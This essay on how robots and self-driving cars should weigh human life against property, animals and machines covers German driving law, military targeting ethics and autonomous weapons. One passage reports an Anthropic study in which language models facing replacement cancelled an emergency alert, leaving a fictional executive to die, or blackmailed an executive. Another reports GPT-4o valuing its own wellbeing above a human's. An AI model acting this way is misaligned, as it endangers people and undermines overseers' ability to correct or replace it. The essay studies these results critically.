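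*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* traces the act back to a government-appointed commission. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and car-industry managers. Its seventh rule requires manufacturers to program cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. That is broader than the act's priority clause, which names only life. Under the commission's rule, a car should wreck a bus shelter if that avoids breaking someone's arm. The act doesn't cover this case explicitly, but a programmer could easily conclude that an arm is more important than a shelter.

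The commission also ranked highly developed animals below people, because they can't have the same status, but above mere property, because they can suffer. When no person is at risk, a car should therefore hit a fence rather than a horse.

It had doubts about its own rule because damage to property, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, could also kill people. Suppose a car can avoid killing a cyclist only by hitting an electrical substation, and there is a 20% chance that the blackout would kill ten hospital patients. Hitting the substation would prevent one death but cause an expected two. A car that applied the rule only to the objects in front of it would still hit the substation, because it is property.

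The commission adopted the simple rule anyway. It reasoned that cars couldn't yet predict such chains of events, and that a rule they could follow would prevent the most harm in most accidents. This reasoning is good for cars, since few come near a substation, but weaker for a robot inside a power station, where the designers know in advance which equipment keeps people alive and can mark it on a map.

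The latest revision of the act kept the priority clause. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundestag, 2026), changed section 1e only to allow cars with a European type approval on the roads as well. Parliament passed the bill in March 2026 without further changes to that section, and it took effect on 1 July, according to *Points trading banned* (Denner, 2026).

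The clause matters most when it conflicts with the owner's interests. Under the *Road Traffic Act*, the holder of a self-driving vehicle must pay for the harm it does even if nobody was at fault, but only up to €10 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident. If a driverless lorry were carrying €30 million worth of its owner's paintings, software that minimised the owner's expected losses would run over a pedestrian rather than drive into a lake. Courts might make somebody pay more if they found fault, but the pedestrian is better off if the software is not allowed to weigh human life against property.

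### What a tiny risk is worth

The German clause applies when a car can't avoid doing harm, but a strict human priority rule applies to every choice, and it gives absurd results when the choice is between very small risks.

Suppose a $5 million drilling machine beside a public path has developed a fault, with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone before a mechanic arrives. The robot in charge can remove the risk by driving the machine into a quarry. Under lexical priority it must do so, because even this small reduction in the risk to human life comes before saving the machine.

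Governments use the *value of a statistical life* to deal with small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about this size. The figure measures how much people spend on small improvements in safety, and doesn't mean that anyone may buy a particular person's death for that amount.

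At $10 million per statistical life, the risk on the path is worth

$10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $1

The robot would destroy $5 million of equipment to avoid it. By the same arithmetic, that would be justified only if a life were worth $50 trillion, nearly half of the world's annual output.

Wasting that much money can also lead to deaths. If road barriers save one life for every $2.5 million spent, the money for the drilling machine would save two people. A defender of the rule could say that the robot should count those two people, since they are human too. But then the robot has to work out what else the owner might do with the money, and because almost any sum could save somebody, it would be weighing costs against risks after all.

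The strict rule also means that animals and property almost never affect what the robot does, because two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk to people. For example, braking for a dog slightly raises the chance that the car behind will crash into the robot's car. If braking raises the passengers' risk of death by even one in a billion, the rule requires the car to run the dog over.

One repair is a threshold. The robot ignores any risk to life below, say, one in a million, and gives human life strict priority above it. This saves the drilling machine and the dog. But if ten million robots each ignore a one-in-ten-million risk, someone will probably die, and none of the robots will have spent anything to prevent it. A contractor could also evade the threshold by dividing a dangerous job into twenty steps, each with a risk just below the limit.

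Another repair is to give human life a large but finite weight. If *C* is the cost of the sacrifice, *V* the value of a statistical life and Δ*p* the reduction in the chance of a death, the robot makes the sacrifice when

*C* ≤ *V* × Δ*p*

This handles small risks well. At $10 million per life, ten million robots would each spend up to $1, or $10 million altogether, to prevent one expected death. But it goes badly wrong with large risks. The robot would expose a walker to a 49% chance of death to save the $5 million machine, and let a guard die for certain to save a $20 million warehouse. With a higher *V*, more expensive property would still produce the same result.

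Combining the two approaches works better than using either alone. In the last column of the table, the robot weighs costs against risks to life of up to one in 1,000, and gives life strict priority when the risk is higher.

| Chance of a death that the robot can remove | Value of the risk at $10 million per life | Strict priority | Threshold of one in a million | Weight only | Weight, then priority |
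|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | Wreck the machine | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | Wreck it | Wreck it | Keep it | Keep it |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | Wreck it | Wreck it | Keep it | Wreck it |
| 1 in 3 | $3.3 million | Wreck it | Wreck it | Keep it | Wreck it |

The combination gives more appealing answers, and it is also justified because the $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, which isn't evidence of how they value avoiding large ones. Someone who would accept $100 to run a 1-in-100,000 risk would be unlikely to accept $3.3 million to run a one-in-three risk, so a robot should not use the $10 million figure for both.

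It still has a sudden jump at a risk of one in 1,000. Just below that, the robot will spend at most $10,000, and just above it there is no limit. Designers could smooth the jump by letting the weight rise with the risk. They would also have to add up the risk that a whole job poses to each person, or the contractor with his twenty steps would get round this version too.

German policy works in roughly this way, although nobody there presents it as a formula. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives human life "unconditional priority" in an unavoidable accident, but it accepts that licensed cars will sometimes kill people, provided they do less harm than human drivers. It also writes that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". Human life takes strict priority only in an emergency, which the act doesn't define by a number. If swerving would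 certainly wreck a parked van and staying in lane carries a 2% chance of killing a cyclist, I expect most engineers would have the car swerve, but they have to choose for themselves what percentage justifies swerving.

### Dignity, replaceability and predictability

The main moral argument for the rule comes from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished in 1785 between things that have a price and beings that have dignity. It can be put like this:

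1. If something has a price, something else of equal value can replace it.
2. Nothing can replace a person, because a person's worth doesn't depend on being useful to anyone.
3. So no amount of replaceable things can make up for a person's death.

The argument from dignity is a strong one against running over the pedestrian to save the paintings, but it doesn't show that the robot must wreck the drilling machine to spare the walkers on the path a small risk. People accept a small risk of dying when they drive to the shops for milk, and nobody thinks this compromises their dignity. A Kantian can agree, because respecting people includes letting them run small risks for their own purposes, although the walkers haven't been asked. Dignity therefore supports giving human life strict priority when someone is in serious danger of dying, and a more flexible rule elsewhere.

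A second argument is that machines are easy to replace. The manufacturer can load a copy of the robot's software into a new body, and the owner has lost only money. This explains well why the warehouse robot should let the shelf crush it, but it doesn't cover all property. A medieval manuscript can't be replaced, yet most of us still want a fire robot to let it burn and rescue a caretaker instead, so replaceability can't be the whole reason.

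The rule is also predictable. A pedestrian doesn't need to know what a lorry is carrying to know it will stop for him, an inspector can test the software with a dummy and an expensive obstacle, and an owner can't quietly set the value of his cargo above a child's life. Thieves can exploit this predictability by standing in the road to make the lorry stop, but a decent human driver would also stop, and an owner can insure against robbery.

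Poor sensors are a more serious limit on predictability. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for a toddler will follow the rule and drive into a wall. The rule gives engineers a reason to reduce false alarms, because each one can now cause expensive damage.

### What animals are owed

Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse objected in a 2022 article that writers on AI ethics had largely ignored animals, although machines already affect huge numbers of them on farms and roads. Singer argues more broadly that an interest matters because of what it is like for the one who has it. He thinks pain is bad for a pig for much the same reason that it is bad for a person, so equal pain should count equally, whatever the species.

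Singer objects to the idea that no amount of animal suffering could ever outweigh any human interest. That objection doesn't commit him to saving a dog instead of a child. He has long held that death is usually a greater loss for someone who has plans for the future, and children also have parents who will grieve for decades.

Defenders of the human priority rule can answer part of the objection by pointing out that the rule protects only human life, and not every human interest. A car may then brake hard for a dog even if the passenger spills coffee on his shirt. But a strict version of the rule would forbid this too, because braking is never perfectly safe for the passenger. Suppose a barn with 1,000 pigs is on fire, and opening the doors would delay a robot by half a minute and raise a firefighter's risk of death by one in a million. The strict rule would require the robot to let the pigs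 burn. At $10 million per life, the firefighter's extra risk is worth $10, and many firefighters would accept it without being asked.

Singer and Tse make a good case against giving human life strict priority when the risk to people is low. Combining weights with priority can accommodate their objection, but the robot would need a weight for animal suffering as well as for property. The commission's ranking of horses above fences is a start, but it gives animals no protection when there is any risk to people.

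If human life ranks higher because people can reason and plan, it is hard to explain why a newborn baby, who can do less of either than a dog, should rank above the dog. Singer accepts that species alone can't justify the difference. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was acceptable to side with our own species, much as it is to care more about one's own family. I find neither answer fully satisfying, since family loyalty doesn't usually entitle anyone to let strangers die in a fire.

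A robot's designer has a sound practical reason to put all humans in one category, whether or not Singer is right about the philosophy. A robot that ranked lives by mental ability would have to assess minds through a camera in less than a second, and its mistakes would fall mainly on babies and on people with disabilities or dementia. Treating every human alike protects them from those mistakes.

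### Machines that might have interests

The rule assumes that wrecking a machine harms only its owner, which would be wrong if the machine could suffer or had an interest in continuing to exist. Nobody has shown that this is true of any machine. But *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. A language model's statements about whether it has feelings are little help, because it has learned from human writing how people talk about theirs.

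Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, gave the best-known answer in 2010 in an essay with the deliberately provocative title "Robots Should Be Slaves". By "slave" she meant a servant that people own, and she later regretted the word because of its history. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People design robots, and decide what goals and abilities they have.
2. So whether a robot ever has a moral claim on us is up to the people who build it.
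3. Robots with such claims would take time, money and concern away from humans, and would let owners and manufacturers blame the machine for what they had done.
4. So people shouldn't build them.

She also wanted designers to make robots easy to replace, with backups of what they have learned. If the warehouse robot is built that way, nobody needs to feel torn when the shelf falls.

Bryson is right that this is a choice, and a company that sells guard robots has no good reason to make them capable of suffering. The second step of her argument is weak because we don't know what makes a brain conscious, so an engineer might build a conscious machine without intending to or finding out. Her argument also gives no guidance once such a machine exists. Parents have more duties towards a child because they chose to have it, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that people who created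 a machine with human-like feelings would owe it special care for a similar reason.

Suppose they are right and such a machine exists. It would be wrong to wreck it for fun or to save a small repair bill, which would put it somewhere near animals in the ranking. That wouldn't mean it should count equally with a person in an emergency. A company could run a million copies of it. If each copy counted as much as a human being, a rescue robot would have to save the company's data centre before a town of 10,000 people, and anyone who wanted priority could buy more computers. A defender of the machines could answer that this shows only that they are hard to count, not that they count for nothing. That seems right to me, but while it is so uncertain whether machines have any interests, wrongly putting people first in an emergency is much safer than wrongly treating machines as their equals.

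### What robots and language models actually do

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Michael Ahn described AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a group of office robots and then checked those tasks against a written "robot constitution". The first rules came from Asimov's Three Laws, with changes to the two parts that fail most obviously. The team dropped the clause about inaction, and it put the robot's survival above obedience because people were more likely to request something that would damage the robots than the robots were to refuse something important. More specific rules kept the robots away from tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment.

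The following year, Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, generated such constitutions automatically. Given an ordinary photograph from a home or office, a model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and a second model edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, together with rules that would exclude the bad ones. The result was the ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable. The benchmark also includes questions based on hospital reports of injuries. In one example, a child is watching a recycling robot, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the rubbish.

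The model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time with the best generated constitution, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Letting a model amend the rules also helped, raising one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Very short constitutions, such as an instruction to do what is best for humanity, relied more on the model already behaving well, while long, detailed ones were more robust when someone had tampered with the model.

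The 84.3% is the share of questions on which the model agreed with people, not the share of cases in which a robot put human life first. Many of the questions are about ordinary carelessness, like leaving a stove on, and a model loses marks for rejecting a harmless instruction as well as for accepting a dangerous one. Still, it disagreed with people on about one question in six, and I wouldn't want a robot with that record to be a child's only protection from a rubbish crusher. A mechanical cut-out that stops the arm when someone is close would help more than another page of rules.

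Google DeepMind released a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. It includes videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, so a model also has to judge when to step in. In April 2026 the company said that its Gemini Robotics-ER models recognised injury risks better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. A robot has to recognise a danger to put people first, but recognising it doesn't show what the robot would give up to prevent it. A direct test would have the same robot choose between protecting a person and protecting a vase, a dog or itself, and would vary the size of the risk.

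In a June 2025 study called *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave language models control of a fictional company's email and told them that they were about to be replaced. In the most extreme scenario, the executive behind the decision was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a deadly temperature. An automatic alert was on its way to the emergency services, but the model could cancel it using a feature meant for false alarms. Most of the models tested cancelled the alert in at least some runs, leaving the fictional executive to die.

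This plainly breaks the human priority rule, and it is worse than failing to help because the model stopped help that was already coming.

The researchers called the setup extremely contrived. The models also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans, so the result can't be attributed to a wish to survive alone. The relevant facts sat close together in a few emails, which may have suggested what the models were expected to do next, and the models had few other ways to avoid replacement. No sensible person would give a language model sole control of an emergency alarm. The study shows that models could make this choice under pressure, but not how often they would do so at work.

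The models also may not have believed the story. In the study's blackmail scenario, where a model could threaten to reveal an executive's affair, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. If the server room scenario had a similar pattern, the overall results may understate what a model would do if it were convinced the situation was real.

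Anthropic has since reported that no model from Claude Haiku 4.5 (released in October 2025) onwards chose blackmail in this evaluation, whereas an earlier model did so in up to 96% of runs. This large improvement suggests that training can change the behaviour. But the scenarios had been public for months by then, and newer models are better at detecting tests. A more useful test would use an unpublished scenario that sets a person's life against something more mundane than the model's own survival, such as an expensive pump.

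## Whose life counts when humans are on both sides

The human priority rule requires a robot to choose the action that is safest for human life. This is clear enough when the choice is between harming a person and wrecking a van. In war, almost every action is safer for some people and more dangerous for others, and the rule doesn't specify whose danger counts or how to add it up.

Suppose an enemy crew of four is about to fire rockets from a house in the village beside the depot. They are aiming at a town in the army's own country. Five villagers live in the house and can't get out. The army can wait, bomb the house or send soldiers to storm it, with these invented numbers of expected deaths:

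| | Wait | Bomb | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Soldiers | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Villagers in the house | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Rocket crew | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the crew's lives count the same as everyone else's, the totals are 7, 9 and 8, and the army should wait. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, because the crew could save everybody by putting down the rockets. Under this rule, the crew could also make itself safer by bringing more men.

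**Save the greater number**, leaving out the crew. The totals become 7, 5 and 4, so the army should storm the house.

**Favouring one's own side** means counting only townspeople and soldiers. This gives 7, 0 and 2, so the army should bomb. It should bomb even if fifty villagers are in the house, unless another rule limits the harm to them.

**Spare those who did not create the danger.** This rule explains why the crew's lives count for less, but it is unclear about the soldiers, who didn't launch the rockets but create a new danger by storming the house. If only civilians count, the totals are 7, 5 and 2, and the army should storm. It should do so even if six soldiers would die, whereas the rule of saving the greater number would then favour the bomb.

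### Whether the numbers count

The American philosopher John Taurek denied that saving more people is better in itself. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If the drug belonged to the person who needs all of it, he could take it without wronging the other five.
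2. If five deaths were so much worse than one that a stranger had to save the five, the owner would have to save them too.
3. So a stranger doesn't have to save the five either.

Taurek also argued that losses don't add up across people. Each of the five would lose one life, just as the single person would, and nobody would suffer five deaths.

The second step is the weak one. If Quong is right that we may give our own lives extra weight, the owner may keep the drug, but that reason doesn't apply to a stranger or a robot.

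Another common reply to Taurek doesn't require adding up losses. If one person on each side needs the drug, a coin toss is fair. If a third person joins one side and we still toss the coin, his presence has made no difference to what we do. Taurek could answer that the third person still gets a 50% chance of living.

But six people who didn't yet know which of them would need the whole drug would have good reason to reject a coin toss. It gives each of them a 50% chance of surviving, while a policy of saving the five gives each an 83% chance. Taurek similarly accepted that a public service such as a coastguard may rescue the larger group if the people who share the service have agreed to that policy. An army's robot is a public service for the townspeople and the soldiers, but the villagers in the house haven't agreed to any such policy.

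Drawing lots between the three options would lead to 5.3 deaths on average, not counting the crew, compared with four for storming. The number of deaths should matter here, though it doesn't settle whether a soldier's life counts the same as a villager's.

### Soldiers or foreign civilians

Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, gave a ranking in their 2005 paper *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror*. A state should protect its own civilians first, together with any others under its effective control. Its soldiers come next, and then civilians outside its control. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, set out the reasoning, which is roughly:

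1. A citizen who becomes a soldier keeps his right to life, so the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him.
2. Defending its citizens is such a reason.
3. In territory that the state doesn't control, it isn't responsible for the fact that terrorists operate among civilians.
4. So the state has no sufficient reason to endanger soldiers in order to spare those civilians.

Kasher applied this to a building much like the one in the village and concluded that the army must strike from the air. He imagined the soldier asking, "Why does my state prefer an enemy citizen over me?" Bohrer and Osiel point out that Kasher and Yadlin didn't consider whether the answer changes when the extra risk to soldiers is slight.

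Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered them in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009). They argued that a soldier is trained and armed to injure others, and shouldn't shift his risk onto people who aren't. An army can't claim that civilian deaths are unintended unless its soldiers actively try to avoid them, including by accepting some risk themselves. According to Bohrer and Osiel, Margalit and Walzer don't demand suicidal risks, or risks that would make the mission almost impossible.

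They tested this by imagining that Hezbollah had captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) quotes their conclusion that an army should treat foreign civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". If Israel would storm the kibbutz to avoid bombing captured Israelis, it should also storm it if the captives are foreigners.

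In a June 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin said that Margalit and Walzer had misrepresented them. Kasher and Yadlin held that Manara called for police methods, which allow no collateral damage, because it was in Israel. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army doesn't have effective control of a place it needs to attack. They were right, because Israel's legal authority over a captured Manara wouldn't help its soldiers enter it.

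Kasher and Yadlin also insisted that an army must try to reduce civilian deaths. They said this may require sacrifices, but not ones that put soldiers in danger. They pointed to more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel made during its 2008–09 campaign in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people always stay behind because they are old, sick or afraid of looters, or because they have nowhere to go. The army has to check whether anyone is still there, and checking is dangerous.

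A more serious objection was that the guideline would forbid all collateral damage, since no state accepts such damage when fighting crime at home. But a state may storm a building full of its own citizens knowing that some will probably die, if leaving them there would be worse. Under the guideline, the army should accept no more deaths among foreigners than it would accept among its own citizens in the same situation.

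Kasher and Yadlin's best point is that states owe their own citizens more than they owe foreigners. Margalit and Walzer agree that a state may endanger soldiers to rescue its own hostages without having to do the same for foreign hostages. Replying to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues later that summer, they added that the United States owes health care to Americans and not to Afghans. But the villagers in the house are asking the army not to kill them, and people can ask that of any army, even one that owes them no protection or health care.

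A letter in The New York Review of Books pointed out that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, for whom death isn't an occupational risk as it is for professionals. This makes it worse to endanger them, but the villagers didn't choose their situation either, and a conscript's complaint is against the state that drafted him.

Margalit and Walzer have the better argument, but they don't give a number that a programmer could use. In the example, storming instead of bombing would kill two more soldiers and save three villagers. Kasher and Yadlin would refuse to storm. The philosopher David Luban, whom Bohrer and Osiel discuss as a third position, values soldiers' and civilians' lives equally, so he would probably agree to it. Margalit and Walzer might agree even if storming saved only one villager.

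Bohrer and Osiel find no clear answer in international law. They also describe what happened when NATO accepted more risk to its soldiers in Afghanistan. From 2009 it relied less on close air support, and more of its soldiers died. Pressure to withdraw grew at home, and NATO returned to using air power, which killed more civilians.

### When a robot takes the soldier's place

If a robot can storm the house as carefully as the soldiers, the expected deaths fall to two villagers and the crew. Bombing and storming are then equally safe for the army's own side, so Kasher and Yadlin's ranking gives no reason to prefer the bomb. Their duty to reduce harm to bystanders therefore favours the robot. A wrecked robot is the kind of loss they accepted, since it puts no soldier in danger. The robot can also check whether anyone has ignored the warnings.

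Their argument still partly holds if people have to go with the machine. An operator may need to stay close because the enemy is jamming the radio, and medics may have to enter the house afterwards.

The ranking of the state's own civilians above foreign ones doesn't depend on soldiers. Suppose the robot takes longer than a bomb, and in the extra time the crew launches one rocket that kills a townsperson. Waiting for the robot would then save three villagers but lead to the death of one of the army's own civilians. Kasher and Yadlin therefore have a reason to bomb, and it is just as strong when a machine replaces the soldiers.

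The original dispute would return if the robot were worse than soldiers at recognising people. It might kill four villagers where soldiers would kill two. Sending it would save two soldiers but kill two more villagers, shifting risk onto civilians just as bombing does. Margalit and Walzer would then have reason to send the soldiers.

### The numbers armies have used

In Iraq in 2003, American planners used a threshold of 30 expected civilian deaths, which they called a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. Human Rights Watch reported that year that all 50 acknowledged American air strikes on Iraqi leaders had missed them. The threshold limited only the expected harm, and planners had badly overestimated the advantage. By 2016, according to USA Today, commanders fighting Islamic State could approve some strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians.

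A cut-off only determines who must approve a strike, but a busy officer can easily come to treat it as the number of deaths he is allowed to cause. If the cut-off is 30, he also has an incentive to estimate 29 deaths when the honest estimate is 31.

The reported limits on civilian harm in Israel's Gaza campaign come mainly from unnamed officers. Those who spoke to Yuval Abraham for his 2024 investigation of Lavender said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. It said that in earlier conflicts many strikes had gone ahead only if officers expected to harm no civilians, and that the limit rarely reached ten.

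The army told Abraham that it assesses each target individually and doesn't attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces followed the law. Walzer, quoted in Haaretz (2026), noted reports that Israel had altered its casualty ratio to allow more civilian deaths. He said he found it hard to be specific from New York, but he thought that destroying 40 flats because of an observation post on the roof was disproportionate.

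A limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the total, since a thousand strikes, each within a limit of 15, could kill 15,000 civilians. If the officers' account is right, the limit also fails Margalit and Walzer's test, because no government would knowingly kill 15 of its own citizens to reach one junior militant.

### Passengers, pedestrians and the German ban

Car buyers also favour their own side. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed Americans online for *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect them. Asked to rate their likelihood of buying a self-driving car from 0 to 100, respondents gave a median of 59 if no law required such sacrifices and 21 if one did.

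The researchers worried that such a law could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars would kill only 100 if everyone switched to them. A sacrifice rule might reduce that to 95. If half the drivers refused to switch because of the rule, about 548 people would die. These figures are invented, and people who have never owned a self-driving car may not know what they would buy. But the worry is reasonable as long as the emergencies are much rarer than the ordinary crashes that the cars prevent.

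It doesn't follow that the passenger's life should count for more. He benefits from the journey that creates the danger, while the pedestrian may get nothing from it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took this view in its ninth rule, which forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who aren't involved.

The same rule forbids distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The Road Traffic Act's clause against ranking people makes this a requirement for the car's software, which may not favour a child over an old man.

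German law has more difficulty with weighing the number of lives at stake. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because doing so would treat the innocent people on board as mere objects. The commission also refused to offset one victim against another, but said that programming cars to injure fewer people could be justified. It distinguished the two by when the decision is made. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so the programming can lower everyone's risk. The six people reject Taurek's coin for the same reason, which holds only if the risk falls for everyone.

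The ban on ranking would also be a sensible rule for a sentry. It forbids distinctions based on who people are, so the robot couldn't value a villager's life less because of her age or, on a natural reading, her nationality. It would still let the robot treat a man aiming a rocket differently from his neighbour, because that difference depends on what he is doing.

### Exchange rates between lives

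A language model could break such a ban without anyone having programmed it to. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to calculate how many lives of one nationality a model would exchange for lives of another. Their method had four steps:

1. They gave the model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from a terminal illness, and made it choose A or B. They repeated each question 20 times, half of them with the options swapped.
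2. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*), a number for how strongly the model favours it, and a variance *σ*²(*x*) for how much its answers waver. They chose the values that best fitted this formula, where Φ turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability:

   P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))]

3. For each group of people, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* of them: *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.
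4. They compared the curves to find how many people from one group had the same utility as a given number from another.

If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*). With invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 1.15 for the difference in *b*, the rate is about 10. On such a curve, going from ten lives saved to 100 adds only as much utility as going from one to ten, so a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio of lives.

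GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. When comparing extra years of healthy life for particular individuals, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The same model may deny that it prefers one country's people when asked directly.

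GPT-4o answered consistently. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to its answers on a broad set of outcomes, and these correctly predicted 92% of its choices on new pairs, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. But a model can answer consistently even if it has misunderstood the question.

The model had to choose which "state of the world" it would prefer, and the prompt didn't include the fact that the people in the other option would die. A model could interpret this as a choice between two pieces of good news. A critic who reran the published code got an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life, fairly close to the original result. When he reworded each option to state who would be saved and who would die, the rate fell to 1.7.

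Mantas Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to compare news about the world, but agreed that his team should have been clearer about whether one outcome excluded the other. He also said that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. The result about the model's own wellbeing has a similar problem. The prompt called the model "you", and in the critic's smaller test GPT-4o mini valued "you" much more than "you" followed by a reminder that it was an AI.

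The team had checked whether changes in language, syntax and framing altered the utilities, and reported that the utilities correlated strongly across versions. But a correlation measures whether the pattern stays the same, and it can stay high while every gap between utilities shrinks, so it gives little assurance about the size of an exchange rate.

Forcing a choice may also exaggerate small preferences, because a model that leans very slightly towards one option could pick it all 20 times. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o say that it was indifferent, and the main findings about unequal valuation did not replicate. In their separate test of five models, reversing the order of a survey's answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

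arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, reran the experiment with newer models and again reported unequal rates. That is weak evidence, since repeating the same kind of question on more models also repeats any fault in the question.

So GPT-4o probably favoured some nationalities when it had to choose, but the ratio of ten to one is weak evidence of what it would do with a real decision. An army that planned to use a language model could test this more directly by giving it pairs of reports about the house with the rocket crew, identical except for the villagers' nationality, and checking whether the recommendation ever changes.

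## Whether the decision to kill should stay with people

Even if a robot gave every life the same weight, the question of who should decide to kill would remain. Suppose the depot robot has become better than any guard at recognising attackers. The army could let it fire on its own, or require the guard to press a button before it can fire. If the guard makes more mistakes than the robot, more people will die with the button than without it. Anyone who would still keep the button needs a reason that holds even when the robot is better than the guard at recognising attackers.

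### Who answers for a wrongful death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have plainly surrendered. Nothing in it has broken. It has calculated that prisoners would be too expensive to guard. Sparrow asked whom a court could blame, and concluded that there was nobody:

1. An army may use a weapon only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
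2. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned the army that the machine might choose badly. A machine that learns will also make choices they couldn't foresee.
3. Blaming the officer who sent it is unfair, because he didn't make the choice and couldn't control it.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nobody can punish it.
5. So an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow thinks we owe even our enemies what the first premise requires, because their lives are worth enough that somebody should answer for taking them. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who can act beyond his commander's control but is too young to bear the full blame.

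The third premise is the doubtful one. An officer who knows that one in 50 of the people his robot shoots is harmless can't claim to be surprised when one of 50 victims is a farmer. If nobody could tell him how often the robot makes mistakes, he was reckless to send it. Sparrow could answer that the robot, unlike a stray shell, chose its victim, but the officer decided to let it choose. Similarly, a man who lets a dog he can't control loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though the dog chose which child to bite.

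Criminal law is a bigger difficulty, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. An officer who relied on a well-tested machine had neither, so the farmer's family might get compensation from the state without anyone being guilty of a crime. But many human mistakes also lead to no criminal conviction. The US Navy punished nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, which killed 290 people.

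Machines do make it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else, as Palantir did when it said it wasn't responsible for the data behind the Minab strike. An army can limit this by naming one officer before each mission who will answer for what the robot does. This is fair if the officer has seen the test results, can restrict where and when the robot fires, and may refuse to send it, but an officer with no say would only be a scapegoat. Sparrow's argument is therefore a good reason for rules about who may send a robot and on what terms, but not for a complete ban.

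### Dignity

Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that letting machines choose whom to kill might be wrong even if they obeyed the law of war perfectly. His argument, in outline:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must recognise that a human life is at stake and consider whether ending it is justified.
2. A machine can match someone to a target profile, but it can't understand what his death would mean.
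3. So if a machine makes the decision, nobody has considered that person's life.
4. Killing him in this way treats him as an object and violates his dignity, even if he was a lawful target.

Campaigners and officials have taken up the argument. Human Rights Watch (2018) told governments that such weapons would reduce their targets, both soldiers and civilians, to objects. In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made a similar point about the value of life, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

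Sparrow gave a version of the argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that relies less on what goes on inside the machine. He argued that enemies still owe each other a minimal kind of respect, and that sending a machine to kill expresses the view that the enemy isn't worth a person's attention. A soldier who mutilates a corpse also shows disrespect, though the dead man feels nothing. Sparrow accepts that what an act expresses depends partly on convention.

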